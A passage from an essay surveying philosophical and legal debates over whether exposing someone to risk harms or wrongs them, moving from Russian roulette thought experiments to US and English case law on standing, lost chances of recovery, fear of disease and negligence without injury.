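| Abnormality of the harm | High or very low, depending on whether we mention the blank | High, unless we mention where the bullet is | High, if illness would need no explanation beyond the dust | Implausible, and Smith doesn't claim it | Yes for roulette, but the builder still needs an excuse |

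## The case that only materialized harm counts

The claim that only materialized harm counts can mean that a pure risk never harms the person exposed to it, though it may wrong her. Perry, Rowe and Bowen all hold some version of this view. The claim can also mean, more strongly, that a pure risk doesn't even wrong her. Hurd (2003) takes this view in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, and Judith Jarvis Thomson came close to it by denying that we have a right against risks of harm.

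The claim that exposure didn't harm the sleeper is different from the claim that it didn't wrong her, but the two are easy to confuse because the same arguments seem to support both. On the counterfactual account, exposure didn't harm her if it left her no worse off. To conclude that it didn't wrong her either, we would also have to show that nobody can wrong a person without leaving her worse off.

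### Two victims with the same burns

Perry's argument from determinism and Rowe's cases both depend on what kind of probability a risk is, but Bowen's example of the two electric shocks does not. Suppose a man with a faulty generator exposes Ruth to a 0.5 chance, and Sam to a 0.25 chance, of a shock that would do either 100 units of harm. Bowen uses the crudest measure of risk-harm, probability times harm, on which the exposure alone does Ruth 50 units of harm and Sam 25.

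If neither of them gets a shock, a believer in risk-harm can easily say that Ruth came off worse. But if both do, Ruth's total is 150 and Sam's is 125, although they have the same burns. Bowen calls this the Magnitude of Harm Problem. He adds that compensation usually depends on how much harm someone has suffered, so the man would owe Ruth more than Sam, which seems odd. Adding the harms together also allows strange trade-offs. If a woman had a 0.5 probability of getting a shock of about 83 units, and got it, her total would also be 125. She would have suffered as much harm as Sam, despite her milder burns, because she had been more likely to get them.

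One might reply that we judge Ruth and Sam equally harmed only because we think of the shocks and forget the exposure. Bowen answers that our judgement stays the same when we ask about all the harm they suffered. A believer in risk-harm could still disagree, but Bowen notes that Finkelstein and Placani share his intuition about similar cases, and both try to arrive at equal totals of harm.

Finkelstein answers that outcome-harm absorbs risk-harm. The exposure harms Ruth and Sam if they escape the shock, but if they get it, the harm of the exposure is not added to the harm of the injury, so the total is 100 for each of them. Bowen objects that this only moves the problem, because the shock now leaves Ruth 50 units worse off than if she had escaped it, and Sam 75.

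| | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shock | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Harm of exposure if there is no shock | 50 | 25 |
| Total harm after a shock, if we add the two harms | 150 | 125 |
| Total harm after a shock, if the injury absorbs the exposure | 100 | 100 |
| What the shock then adds | 50 | 75 |

The last row is less peculiar than Bowen suggests, because the same pattern is familiar from bonds. Suppose a company owes an investor £100, and bad news cuts the chance that it will pay to one in two. The market price of her bond falls to about £50, and if the company defaults, she loses the other £50. Someone with a safer bond might lose £25 at the news and £75 at the default.

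But if the company pays in full, an investor who kept her bond gets her £100 and has lost nothing. Finkelstein needs the harm of exposure to become part of the injury when there is one and to remain when there isn't. Bowen also objects that he can see no principled reason for this difference. The bond example suggests there may not be one, since a fall in expected value lasts only until the outcome is known, whatever that outcome is.

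Saying that anyone who got a shock must have faced a probability of 1 doesn't help, because by the same reasoning anyone who escaped faced a probability of 0 of a shock, and the exposure did them no harm.

Bowen also considers whether the exposure might pre-empt part of the injury. If Ann shoots Beth just before Anna would have, Ann seems to harm Beth, even though Beth would have been no better off if Ann hadn't fired. Perhaps the shock likewise does Ruth the full 100 units of harm while leaving her only 50 worse off. We would still need to know why exposure pre-empts injury. A desire theorist could say that Ruth minded the risk only because she minded the shock, so the risk stops mattering once the shock occurs. This is sensible, but Bowen has already argued that such desires don't affect wellbeing.

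A defender of risk-harm might do better to claim that it is much smaller. Bowen offers probability times harm only as an illustration, and it greatly overstates risk-harm. If the sleeper had fifty years left to live, it would make one round of roulette with an empty chamber as bad for her as losing more than eight of them. Suppose the true figure is a thousandth of that. The totals for Ruth and Sam would be 100.05 and 100.025, and few people's intuitions are precise enough to rule this out. But the round of roulette would then have been only as bad for the sleeper as losing three days. Her housemate could have done her that much harm by carelessly giving her flu, so the harm of exposure can't be what makes the shooter's act so serious.

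### Counting the same danger twice

In Russian roulette, a person already has an excellent reason not to pull the trigger, because the gun might kill someone. Maheshwari observes that people ordinarily give this reason when asked why roulette is wrong, and don't mention any harm in the exposure itself. Rowe points out that if exposure were itself a harm, we would have a further reason not to impose risks. The double-counting objection is that this further reason is the possibility of death counted a second time.

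Ruth's expected outcome-harm is 50, or half of 100. Adding a risk-harm of 50, which she would suffer for certain, doubles the case against exposing her. Absorption reduces the excess but doesn't remove it. Ruth would then have an equal chance of suffering 100 or 50, for an expected total of 75. Sam's expected total would be 43.75 instead of 25.

Counting risk as a harm could change what people ought to do. Suppose a doctor has to choose between a treatment that will certainly do 60 units of harm and one with a 0.5 chance of doing 100 and otherwise none. The risky treatment has the lower expected harm, 50 against 60. But if exposure to the risk counts as a harm of 50 even when the treatment goes perfectly, its expected harm rises to 75. Some patients would prefer the certain harm because they dread the worst result, but they would be giving extra weight to the 100. They wouldn't think they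 had lost 50 if the risky treatment went perfectly.

The double-counting objection fails if exposure to risk harms people separately from the injury risked. A surgeon who considers both a patient's fear and the chance that the operation will kill her is not counting the same harm twice. Someone who thinks risk is itself a harm could similarly say that lost options or an affront to dignity is a separate harm. But then we should ask why this harm gets worse as the threatened injury becomes more likely or more severe. The more closely a theory matches the harm of risk to the expected injury, the harder it is to show that the two are distinct.

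Expected injury gives a shooter a reason not to fire toward a sleeping woman, but once the bullet has missed, there is no longer any chance that it will kill her. If she still has a complaint the next morning, it must rest on something else.

### "No harm, no foul"

Hurd thinks there is no such complaint. Her article criticises the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued in 1972 that people should be liable for injuries when they imposed greater risks on the victims than the victims imposed on them. On his view, an airline should pay if its plane falls on a house, because houses don't endanger planes, but two airlines whose planes collide have endangered each other equally. Fletcher based this on a right to equal security.

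Hurd replies that someone who imposes an unequal risk gains his unfair advantage before anyone gets hurt. On Fletcher's premises, then, people should pay for every such risk, even if no one is injured. They "should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms." She regards this as a reason to reject the premises.

Hurd also doubts that security of this kind is a good. Suppose you walk under a safe hanging from a rope without noticing it, and it doesn't fall. Hurd can't see how your life has gone worse than that of someone who took another street. She agrees with Bowen and Rowe up to this point, but she also endorses the maxim "No harm, no foul", according to which you wrong someone only if you harm them. The roulette player is still culpable, because she was prepared to kill someone for fun. But Hurd uses "culpable" to judge the person and "wrong" to judge what the person did, and the player only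 clicked an empty gun beside a sleeping woman. Hurd admits that people don't ordinarily use "wrong" this way.

The maxim is hard to accept in general. The stranger who naps in your bed and the flight attendant who turns away a passenger he dislikes both seem to wrong people without leaving them worse off. Hurd could call the nap a harm in itself, but she would then need a new reason to deny that exposure is a harm, since her reason was that the person under the safe is no worse off.

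Hurd also says that tort law has never awarded damages for risk alone, and she takes this to reflect the view that only risking harm wrongs nobody. But her own objections to Fletcher suggest a more practical explanation. If courts awarded damages for risk, they would have to weigh the risk from one man's pit bull against the risks from his neighbour's pond, tractor and boomerang, and also count every unlit staircase and dead tree.

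Her other argument is the charge of circularity, which Placani reports from a 1996 article. Presumably the worry is that if harms include all risks of harm, we can't define harm without already using the idea. Harms would also multiply without end, because a risk of being put at risk would be a risk of harm, and so another harm.

A defender can avoid this, as Herington's definition of security does, by first listing particular injuries, such as death and burns, and counting only risks of those. Similarly, we can say that killing and risking killing are both wrong without adding a separate duty not to risk doing wrong.

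### Thomson on a right against risk

Thomson's doubts are harder to answer because they concern what a right against risk could be based on. In "Imposing Risks" she considered a case in which someone plays Russian roulette on you and there is no bullet under the firing pin. She thought it best to say that the player doesn't harm you. In a passage that Maheshwari quotes, she concludes that we can't appeal to the fact that the player harms you to show that he infringes your right, "for there is no such fact."

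This rules out one basis for the right but leaves others open, such as the power the player has over you. But in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) Thomson rejected a right against risks of harm, though Bowen notes that she saw its appeal. Such a right is awkward because if it covers all risks, we infringe it even by making toast, and if it covers only large ones, we face the problem of Smith's polluter and the river.

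Denying that people have a right against risk is also awkward. Maheshwari cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that a moral constraint against harming people must forbid some cases of merely risking harm. Otherwise the roulette player could hardly use it to decide what to do, because she doesn't know whether she is about to harm anyone. A follower of Thomson can answer that the player should hold back because she might infringe the sleeper's right not to be killed. That is a good reason, and it doesn't require an additional right against risk. But it implies that if she goes ahead and the gun doesn't fire, she has infringed no right.

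### The player who got lucky

Suppose two people each play a round of Russian roulette on a sleeping housemate, and only one gun fires. Hurd can say that the players are equally culpable but that only one has wronged anybody. This is somewhat appealing, since we think equally badly of both players and only one has killed someone. Hurd can also support punishing the player whose gun didn't fire, because she allows that the criminal law may punish people for culpability alone.

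Hurd's view has troubling implications for the housemate who survived. It implies that if the lucky player confesses and asks her for forgiveness, she has no wrong to forgive, just as the neighbours have none. It also implies that if she had woken with the gun at her head and said "You have no right to do this", she would have been mistaken, because the chamber happened to be empty.

Consent raises a similar difficulty. If the housemate had freely agreed to the game, she would have much less to complain about, and Placani excludes consented-to risks for similar reasons. Consent normally waives a right, but if the housemate had no right against the exposure, it is unclear what she waived. Hurd can reply that the housemate waived her right not to be shot, in case the gun fired, and that her agreement made the player less culpable. This reply is coherent, but it implies that when the gun doesn't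 fire, playing roulette on someone who begged you not to wrongs her no more than playing it on someone who agreed.

Hurd's best answer may be that people can be culpable *towards* someone. The player treated one particular person's life as a toy, so that person can resent it in a way that the neighbours can't. That would also explain why your housemate owes you an apology if she fires at a heap of pillows believing that you are asleep under them, even though you are in Paris and in no danger. However, once Hurd accepts that people can owe apologies to those they haven't harmed, her disagreement with Bowen looks largely verbal, because she calls culpability what he calls a wrong.

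The pillow example is a problem for Hurd's opponents too. If you have a complaint even though you were in Paris, then you can have one without having been in danger, and the sleeper's complaint may also depend less on her exposure to risk than it seemed.

Placani defends the ordinary view that people can act wrongly whatever the result. She points out that we control our intentions far more than the consequences, and that someone who aims at harm acts for a bad reason. Hurd could accept nearly all of this as an account of culpability, but it doesn't show that the player wronged the sleeper in particular.

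### Explaining the wrong without the harm

Besides their argument from determinism, Parr and Slavny raise the Separation Objection against accounts that explain the wrongness of pure risks by harm or lost autonomy. If an act is wrong, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, and this seems true whatever makes the act wrong. Suppose a librarian juggles the only manuscript of a forgotten poet beside an open fire and doesn't drop it. If this is wrong, it is probably because the manuscript is valuable, whether or not anyone's welfare or autonomy suffered. Similarly, someone who has promised to meet a friend at noon shouldn't casually rely on a bus that is late half the time, even if it arrives early that day.

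On their alternative, the Buck-Passing Account, risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the act wrong. If killing the sleeper would be wrong because she has a right to life, or because of the years she would lose, then roulette is wrong because it makes that violation or loss more likely. This explanation works even if exposure to risk is harmless.

Maheshwari thinks this leaves some cases out. Suppose a murder is wrong partly because of the murderer's intention. A man who tries to kill someone with a half-loaded revolver doesn't make that intention more likely, because he already has it. She also objects that risking a killing just means raising its probability, so the account only repeats that risking is wrong. This second objection seems too harsh, because "you might kill someone" is an informative answer to a person who asks why they shouldn't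 spin the cylinder.

Maheshwari's own version of Unificationism, the Simple Account, appeals to the general fact that killing is wrong. This also answers Thomson. The lucky player killed no one, but the fact that killing is wrong still holds when the chamber is empty or the gun is a fake. The drawback is that this fact holds equally at any odds, so the size of the risk must be added separately to explain why one chance in six is so much worse than one in a billion.

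Neither account shows that the lucky player wronged the sleeper. Making it more likely that you will violate someone's right isn't the same as violating it, so Thomson could accept the Buck-Passing Account and still deny that the sleeper had a right against the risk. For the sleeper to have a complaint of her own, the player must have broken a duty just by playing the round. Kumar bases this duty on the rules the sleeper is entitled to have others follow. Bowen bases it on her right that others not act in ways that could easily have left her much worse off. He also mentions the possibility that our rights depend on the evidence. On that view, the player broke her duty whatever was in the chamber, because her evidence gave a one-in-six chance that she would kill someone for no gain. Maheshwari sees no need to choose between explanations like these and her own, since an act can be wrong for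 several reasons.

### The price of each view

Anyone who thinks that exposure is itself a harm must either accept that Ruth was harmed more than Sam, even though their shocks were identical, or explain why the harm of exposure disappears in exactly the cases that end worst. They could say that this harm is too small for the difference to matter, but then it can't explain why roulette is so serious.

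People who think that exposure wrongs without harming must accept that someone can suffer a grave wrong and have no loss to repair. They also need a way to measure how grave the wrong is that doesn't depend on how badly things went for the victim. Rowe says that imposing a risk is less wrong because the risk isn't itself a harm. This is reasonable if he means that exposure would be worse if it also did harm, but it doesn't follow that the lucky player's offence was minor.

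Hurd has to accept that people often can't know whether anyone has wronged them. Suppose a factory carelessly leaks a chemical that will make one resident in a thousand ill in twenty years. Until then, no resident can know whether the factory's owners wronged her, and of every thousand residents who demand an apology, 999 will have had no claim to one.

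## Risk without injury in the civil courts

If the residents near the leaking factory wanted to sue before anyone fell ill, a US federal court would first ask whether they had standing. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court reads this as requiring a plaintiff to have a personal stake in the dispute. She must show an injury in fact, meaning one that is concrete, affects her in particular, and has happened or is imminent. She must also trace the injury to the defendant's conduct and show that a ruling in her favour would help.

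A risk can matter to this test either as evidence that an injury is coming or as an injury the plaintiff has already suffered. A court can let people sue to prevent a likely injury without believing that the danger has already harmed them. So a successful lawsuit over a risk supports the Risk Harm Thesis only if the court treated the exposure itself as the injury.

### How likely an injury has to be

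In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and human rights, labour and media organisations challenged a 2008 law that let the U.S. government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. The challengers often spoke to people they expected the government to target. An appeals court let them sue because there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would pick up their conversations. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

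Justice Samuel Alito listed five things that would all have to happen: the government would target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law instead of its other powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations in the process. Even if each step had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five would be only 33%.

The "certainly impending" standard is less strict than it sounds. Alito conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of injury, which might lead people to reasonably spend money to avoid it, though neither phrase specifies how probable the injury must be.

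Both thresholds make sense if probability matters only as evidence of an injury still to come. If exposure were itself the injury, a 5% chance of surveillance would be a small injury that the plaintiffs had already suffered. Federal courts will hear a case about the loss of a few dollars, so the injury's small size would not have ruled out the suit, and the Court would have had no reason to ask whether anything worse was impending.

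The plaintiffs also argued that the risk had already cost them money, because they had taken expensive measures to keep their conversations confidential. Maheshwari counts burdensome precautions like these as a harm. The U.S. Supreme Court didn't deny that they had spent the money, but it answered that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to guard against a danger that is not certainly impending. Alito worried that otherwise anyone could get into court by paying to avoid a remote danger, and he noted that the Court had often declined to review intelligence work. These are reasons for judges to stay out of a dispute, and they don't settle whether the plaintiffs were worse off.

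### Small risks to large groups

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted a far smaller risk as grounds to sue in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected to exemptions that let growers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By the estimates before the court, the exemptions gave each person a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would get cancer. The judges had at first thought the risk too small, but on rehearing they changed their minds and let the group sue, though it then lost on other grounds.

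The court multiplied the individual risk by the number of members, which suggests that it didn't see exposure itself as the injury, even though it said that the individual risk was enough for standing. In a group with fifty members, each member would have faced exactly the same risk, but the chance that any of them would get cancer from the exemptions would have been at most about 1 in 2,500. The size of the group matters only if the court was looking for members who would actually get cancer.

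A year later, in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), the same court was much less welcoming. A consumer group complained that a federal standard for tyre-pressure warnings was too weak and would lead to more car accidents. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that plaintiffs in such cases must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. He pointed out that regulation constantly makes small changes to people's risks. If each change let somebody sue, judges would end up supervising work that the Constitution gives to the executive.

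The Supreme Court considered this arithmetic in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* traces the dispute to a 1992 law that required the Forest Service to let the public comment on its management plans. The Service exempted small projects, including the sale of fire-damaged timber, and environmental groups sued. After the groups settled their dispute over one sale in the Sequoia National Forest, none of their members could name another affected site that he had firm plans to visit.

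Justice Stephen Breyer thought this shouldn't matter. Legal Planet's *New Standing Decision* (2009) reproduces a passage from his dissent in which he described timber sales on "many thousands" of small parcels of woodland. The Sierra Club, one of the plaintiffs, had more than 700,000 members, some of whom would almost certainly walk through one of those parcels. Breyer compared this to knowing that it will snow in New England this winter without knowing which towns will get it.

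Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority, rejected what he called a "hitherto unheard-of test" that would let an organisation rely on a "statistical probability" that some of its members faced injury. ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor* quotes him as saying this would "make a mockery" of earlier cases. He wanted the groups to name the members who would suffer.

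Scalia's rule is awkward in cases like Smith's polluted river, where a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. Somebody will probably be poisoned, but nobody can say who, so an organisation of downstream residents might be unable to sue on anyone's behalf until it is too late. Scalia could accept this because he thought the public should take a complaint shared by everyone to Congress or the executive. That view concerns who should deal with the danger, not whether being exposed to it is an injury. Breyer and Scalia both took the relevant injury to be a spoiled walk in the woods, and neither suggested that being at risk of one had already injured 700,000 people.

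### The woman driving home

The credit agency TransUnion compared its customers' names with the US Treasury's list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other security threats. It marked people as potential matches if their names were similar, without checking anything else. Sergio Ramirez discovered this when a dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with these alerts in their files, including himself. TransUnion had sent reports containing the alerts to third parties for 1,853 of them and had kept the other 6,332 files to itself.

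According to the law firm Goodwin (2021), an appeals court let the whole class recover damages because every member had faced a "material risk of harm". In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Kavanaugh held that 1,853 class members had suffered something close to defamation, but that the other 6,332 had no standing to seek damages. He compared the files of those 6,332 to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

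Kavanaugh also gave an example close to the cases philosophers discuss. A woman drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver who is swerving across the lanes, and she arrives safely. He agreed with TransUnion's lawyer that this would ordinarily be a reason to celebrate, not to sue. He added that many of the 6,332 might not know about the alerts, in which case they would first learn of their "injury" when a cheque arrived.

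TransUnion sent out reports on about 23% of the class in seven months. If we treat that share as each member's risk, the risk was higher than the sleeper's one in six, though people who never applied for credit were presumably in less danger.

Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims* explains that a risk can support a request for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It can't support damages once the danger has passed without causing injury. Mayer Brown (2021) quotes the Court's view that "the mere risk of future harm, standing alone" is not concrete enough for damages. The words "standing alone" leave open claims by plaintiffs who suffered something else because of the risk, such as the cost of protecting themselves.

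This distinction fits the view that a risk harms people only if the injury occurs. If exposure were itself a harm, people would already have suffered it by the time the danger passed, and damages would be the obvious remedy. An injunction makes sense on either view, since people have good reason to prevent an injury even if being at risk of it does them no harm.

However, Kavanaugh asked whether the alleged harm closely resembled one that English or American courts had traditionally let people sue over, which is a question about legal history rather than wellbeing. Those courts had allowed suits over some things that leave no lasting damage, including assault, which needs no physical contact. But the victim of an assault has to be aware of the threat. Someone who sleeps through a round of Russian roulette has no claim for assault, and a court following *TransUnion* would find it hard to compare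 her exposure to a traditional harm. Comparison with traditional harms may be a good guide to what Article III allows, but it is weak evidence about whether she was worse off, because common-law judges could have been wrong or could have had practical reasons for not letting her sue.

Justice Clarence Thomas also thought that Kavanaugh had got the history wrong. According to the Federalist Society's summary, he argued that violating a person's private rights has traditionally been enough for a lawsuit, even without further damage. On this view, the 6,332 were in the same position as the landowner in *Dougherty v. Stepp*, whose trespasser had not even cut a bush. Thomas called TransUnion's misconduct "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*.

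Bowen could agree with Kavanaugh that the 6,332 class members were no worse off, and with Thomas that TransUnion still wronged them. Thomas also noted that state courts could still hear such claims, because Article III doesn't bind them. It would be strange if whether TransUnion had injured these people depended on which court they filed in.

### Stolen data and disputed ballots

Since 2021, appeals courts have had to apply this reasoning to cases in which hackers have stolen people's personal data but, as far as anyone knows, haven't used it. Shortly before *TransUnion*, the Eleventh Circuit dismissed such a claim in *Tsao v. Captiva MVP Restaurant Partners* (2021). The plaintiff had eaten at a restaurant chain whose card system had been hacked, and he cancelled his cards as a precaution. The court thought the threat of fraud was too speculative, so it didn't count the trouble of cancelling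 them as an injury.

Other courts have been more willing to hear such claims. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), hackers had put a former employee's bank details and other records on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. The Third Circuit held that she could seek damages if a substantial risk of identity theft had caused her some present harm, such as distress or spending on protection. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the Second Circuit let a woman sue over the theft of her name and Social Security number, although she knew of no misuse. It compared the theft to the public disclosure of private facts, for which people could already sue. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), the Fourth Circuit let people seek damages if their driver's licence numbers had appeared on the dark web, but not if hackers had merely taken them.

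None of these courts needed to treat the risk of fraud as an injury by itself. The plaintiff in *Clemens* could point to her distress and expenses, and the plaintiff in *Bohnak* had already lost some privacy. If a burglar photographs your diary and then loses the camera, he has invaded your privacy even though nobody else will read the diary. A person whose employer carelessly left her records on an open server that no hacker ever found would be much closer to the sleeper, and she would find little support in these decisions.

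The Supreme Court also recognized a present interest where injury was uncertain in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026). Michael Bost, a congressman, objected to Illinois counting postal votes that arrived after election day. Lower courts had dismissed his case, partly because late votes seemed unlikely to cost him his seat. The Court let him sue without showing a substantial risk of losing, holding that candidates have an interest in the rules for counting votes whether or not those rules affect their chances of winning. Someone could try to argue similarly that we have an interest in others taking care, whatever the odds of injury, but a candidate's position in an election is much more specific.

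### Lost chances of recovery

A plaintiff who has standing, or who sues in a court without the federal rule, still needs a legal claim. Negligence, the usual claim for carelessness, requires harm. Courts have come closest to awarding damages for a probability in cases where a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery.

In the English case *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy of thirteen fell from a tree and injured his hip. A hospital missed the injury for five days, and he was left with a permanent disability. The trial judge found that prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding the disability, and awarded him £11,500, a quarter of the full damages. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, overturned the award because the fall had probably destroyed too many blood vessels for the hip to recover even with prompt treatment.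 English courts treat a past event as certain if it more likely than not happened.

In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords voted three to two to reject a claim for a lost chance of cure. A doctor had told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless when it was cancer. The mistake delayed his treatment by nine months and, on the trial judge's figures, cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Even with prompt treatment, he would probably not have been cured, since 42% is below half.

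Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it indefensible that a patient who loses a 60% chance of recovery can get full damages while one who loses a 40% chance gets nothing. But Baroness Hale saw that paying for lost chances would also affect claimants who currently succeed. Defendants would ask to pay only 60% of the damages to the patient who had lost a 60% chance, and almost every injury case would become an argument about percentages. This is a sensible worry about running a legal system, but it doesn't depend on whether Gregg lost anything of value.

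Lord Hoffmann gave a reason closer to Stephen Perry's argument from determinism. He said the law assumes that everything has a determinate cause, even if we don't know what it is. On this view, Gregg's 42% partly reflected what the doctors didn't know about his cancer, and either the delay had deprived him of a cure or it hadn't. The figures were also awkward because Gregg was still alive when the Lords decided his case, about ten years after the mistake, so the early death he was supposedly likelier to suffer had not happened.

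Many American states allow damages for a lost chance of recovery. Adar and Perry explain that courts multiply the reduction in the chance by the damages for the whole injury, so a patient whose chance fell from 42% to 25% would receive 17% of those damages. (Ronen Perry, the co-author, is not the Stephen Perry who denies that risk is a harm.) Bowen used this sum as a crude measure of risk-harm. But courts normally award it only if the patient has died or failed to recover. A patient who lost the same seventeen points and then got well usually receives nothing. The rule therefore looks more like a way to divide responsibility for a bad result whose cause nobody can prove than like compensation for the exposure.

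### Fear of disease and the cost of check-ups

Michael Buckley worked as a pipefitter for the Metro-North railway and spent about an hour a day, for three years, in clouds of asbestos dust. His experts put his added risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease at 1% to 5%. He had no symptoms, but he was frightened and sued the railway for his distress and the cost of extra medical check-ups.

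In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a railway worker's claims for distress and for the cost of medical check-ups. He sued under the federal law on injured railway workers, so standing was not the obstacle. Under that law, a worker with no other injury could recover for distress only after a "physical impact", and the Court held that contact with a substance that might cause disease years later was not one. It doubted that judges and juries could separate serious claims from trivial ones, and feared that paying the many people who were worried would leave less money for the few who became ill. It also refused him a lump sum for check-ups, noting that tens of millions of Americans might have had some exposure that justified extra tests. It left open other arrangements, such as a supervised fund.

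Six years later, in *Norfolk & Western Railway v. Ayers* (2003), the Court let railway workers recover for fear of cancer if they already had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Two equally frightened workers could therefore get different results because only one had scarred lungs. The rule is a reasonable way to screen out invented claims, since a diagnosis is harder to invent than a fear, but it doesn't explain when fear harms people.

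California's rule is stricter about probability. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), people sued Firestone over their fear of cancer after its waste contaminated their wells. The state's highest court held that people without a physical injury must normally show that they will more likely than not get the disease. A reasonable person could be terrified by a 40% chance of cancer, so this rule, too, has more to do with limiting the number of claims than with any view about what makes a life go badly.

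The argument for making defendants pay for medical check-ups is simpler. In *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed* (1984), the D.C. Circuit imagined a motorcyclist who runs a red light and knocks down a man, who lands on his head. A hospital does expensive tests for brain damage and finds none. It seems obvious that the motorcyclist should pay for the tests. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), where a municipal landfill had polluted residents' drinking water. But the court refused to award the residents damages for their increased risk of disease when nobody could say how large that risk was.

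Other state courts refuse to award even the cost of testing. In *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020), residents said that the city's work on its water mains had exposed them to lead. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected their claim for testing costs, holding that an increased risk of harm is not itself an injury. Adar and Perry describe a similar ruling in Oregon, where a smoker sued a tobacco company for negligence over her increased risk of lung cancer.

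Even where courts award the cost of medical check-ups, the award depends as much on whether useful tests exist as on the risk. Suppose two chemicals each give people a 5% chance of cancer, but doctors can detect only one of the cancers early. Only people exposed to the chemical that causes that cancer have useful tests to pay for. People exposed to the other chemical get nothing, although they face at least as much danger and may have more to fear.

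### Suing for negligence alone

Adar and Perry would let people sue for negligence without showing any harm. They don't think risk is a harm, and they call the idea that mere exposure can worsen someone's condition "highly dubious". They argue that carelessly endangering people wrongs them, and that someone can have a legal remedy for a wrong without suffering a loss.

Adar and Perry first argue that the present law contradicts itself. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach. They understand the duty as one to keep foreseeable risks to other people at a reasonable level. On their view, a driver commits a legal wrong as soon as he drives carelessly, but the law gives nobody a remedy until he hits someone. By contrast, people can sue for trespass or breach of contract without proving any loss.

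*Unrealized Torts*, by John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, treats the duty in negligence as a duty to avoid injuring people. Adar and Perry rightly reply that the law has never imposed an absolute duty of this kind, since a careful driver who hits a pedestrian hasn't been negligent. But there could be a duty not to injure people *through carelessness*. A driver would break that duty only if he was careless and somebody got hurt, so requiring harm would be consistent with it. Whether people owe each other this duty or a stricter one is a moral question, and we can't settle it by listing the parts of a negligence claim.

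Adar and Perry's moral argument is more persuasive. A careless driver takes more freedom than he is due and leaves others with less safety than they are due, even if they never find out. Adar and Perry also argue that waiting for an accident is inefficient. American judges often call conduct negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a $50 guard rail would prevent $100 of expected injuries. If a court can already see this, it might as well order the owner to install the rail now as make him pay after someone falls.

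An injunction of this sort is the best part of their proposal. Buckley couldn't have used negligence law to make the railway stop exposing him to asbestos even while he was still breathing it. Where the danger is over, Adar and Perry suggest other remedies:

- A court could award nominal damages, a token sum that recognises the wrong.
- It could award punitive damages if the conduct was outrageous, as the roulette player's was.
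- It could make a defendant hand over what he saved by not taking precautions.
- More cautiously, it could award a sum equal to the expected harm.

None of these sums would compensate the victim for a loss, so none of them requires the exposure to have harmed her.

Ernest Weinrib, a theorist of private law, argues that injury singles out one plaintiff from everyone else the defendant endangered. Adar and Perry reply that the duty of care already connects the defendant to each person he endangered. This seems right, since ten people whom a driver narrowly misses can each have their own complaint. Goldberg and Zipursky's worry is harder to dismiss. They think people need some freedom to make harmless mistakes without having to answer for them in court. Adar and Perry say the standard of care already leaves enough freedom, because it forbids only unreasonable risks. But nearly everyone drives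 carelessly now and then, and a legal system can reasonably decide not to pursue every lapse, even if each one wrongs somebody.

Judge Frank Easterbrook raised an economic objection in a 2002 case about defective tyres. If a company pays for both the risk and the injuries, it pays more than the harm it causes and may become too cautious. Deducting the earlier award from a later award for the injury would reduce this excess but not remove it, as in Ruth's case.

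Adar and Perry answer that a company can avoid all these payments by taking reasonable care, so higher payments needn't make it take more care than that. They admit that this assumes courts don't make mistakes. A company can reasonably refuse to spend $150 to prevent $100 of expected harm. But if it expects courts to wrongly call this negligent and make it pay double, or $200, it will spend the $150. To prevent double payment, they suggest letting each person sue only once, over either the risk or the injury. They concede that this may seem harsh. It surely would to someone who accepted a small award for a 2% risk of cancer and then got cancer.

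The number of possible lawsuits is another problem. If a careless act gives each person a 1% chance of injury, there are a hundred possible plaintiffs for every one who can sue today. Adar and Perry expect few of them to go to court, because most people never learn about the risks they run and many who do won't think a lawsuit worth the trouble. They are probably right, but this means their reform would do little for victims of pure risks. It would mainly help people who know they are in danger and can still do something about it.

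### Paying for risk by other means

If David McCarthy's theory is right, existing law may already compensate people for risk. McCarthy thinks that we have a right against others imposing risks of harm on us, and that anyone who infringes it owes us compensation. Handfield and Pisciotta explain that this compensation can take different forms. Someone who exposes you to a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 could give you $10 now, or guarantee to pay you $100 if you lose it. The guarantee leaves your prospects as good as before, even if you never collect anything. Ordinary negligence law gives people roughly this guarantee, so a court can award damages only to the injured without denying that everyone else exposed to the risk had a right against it.

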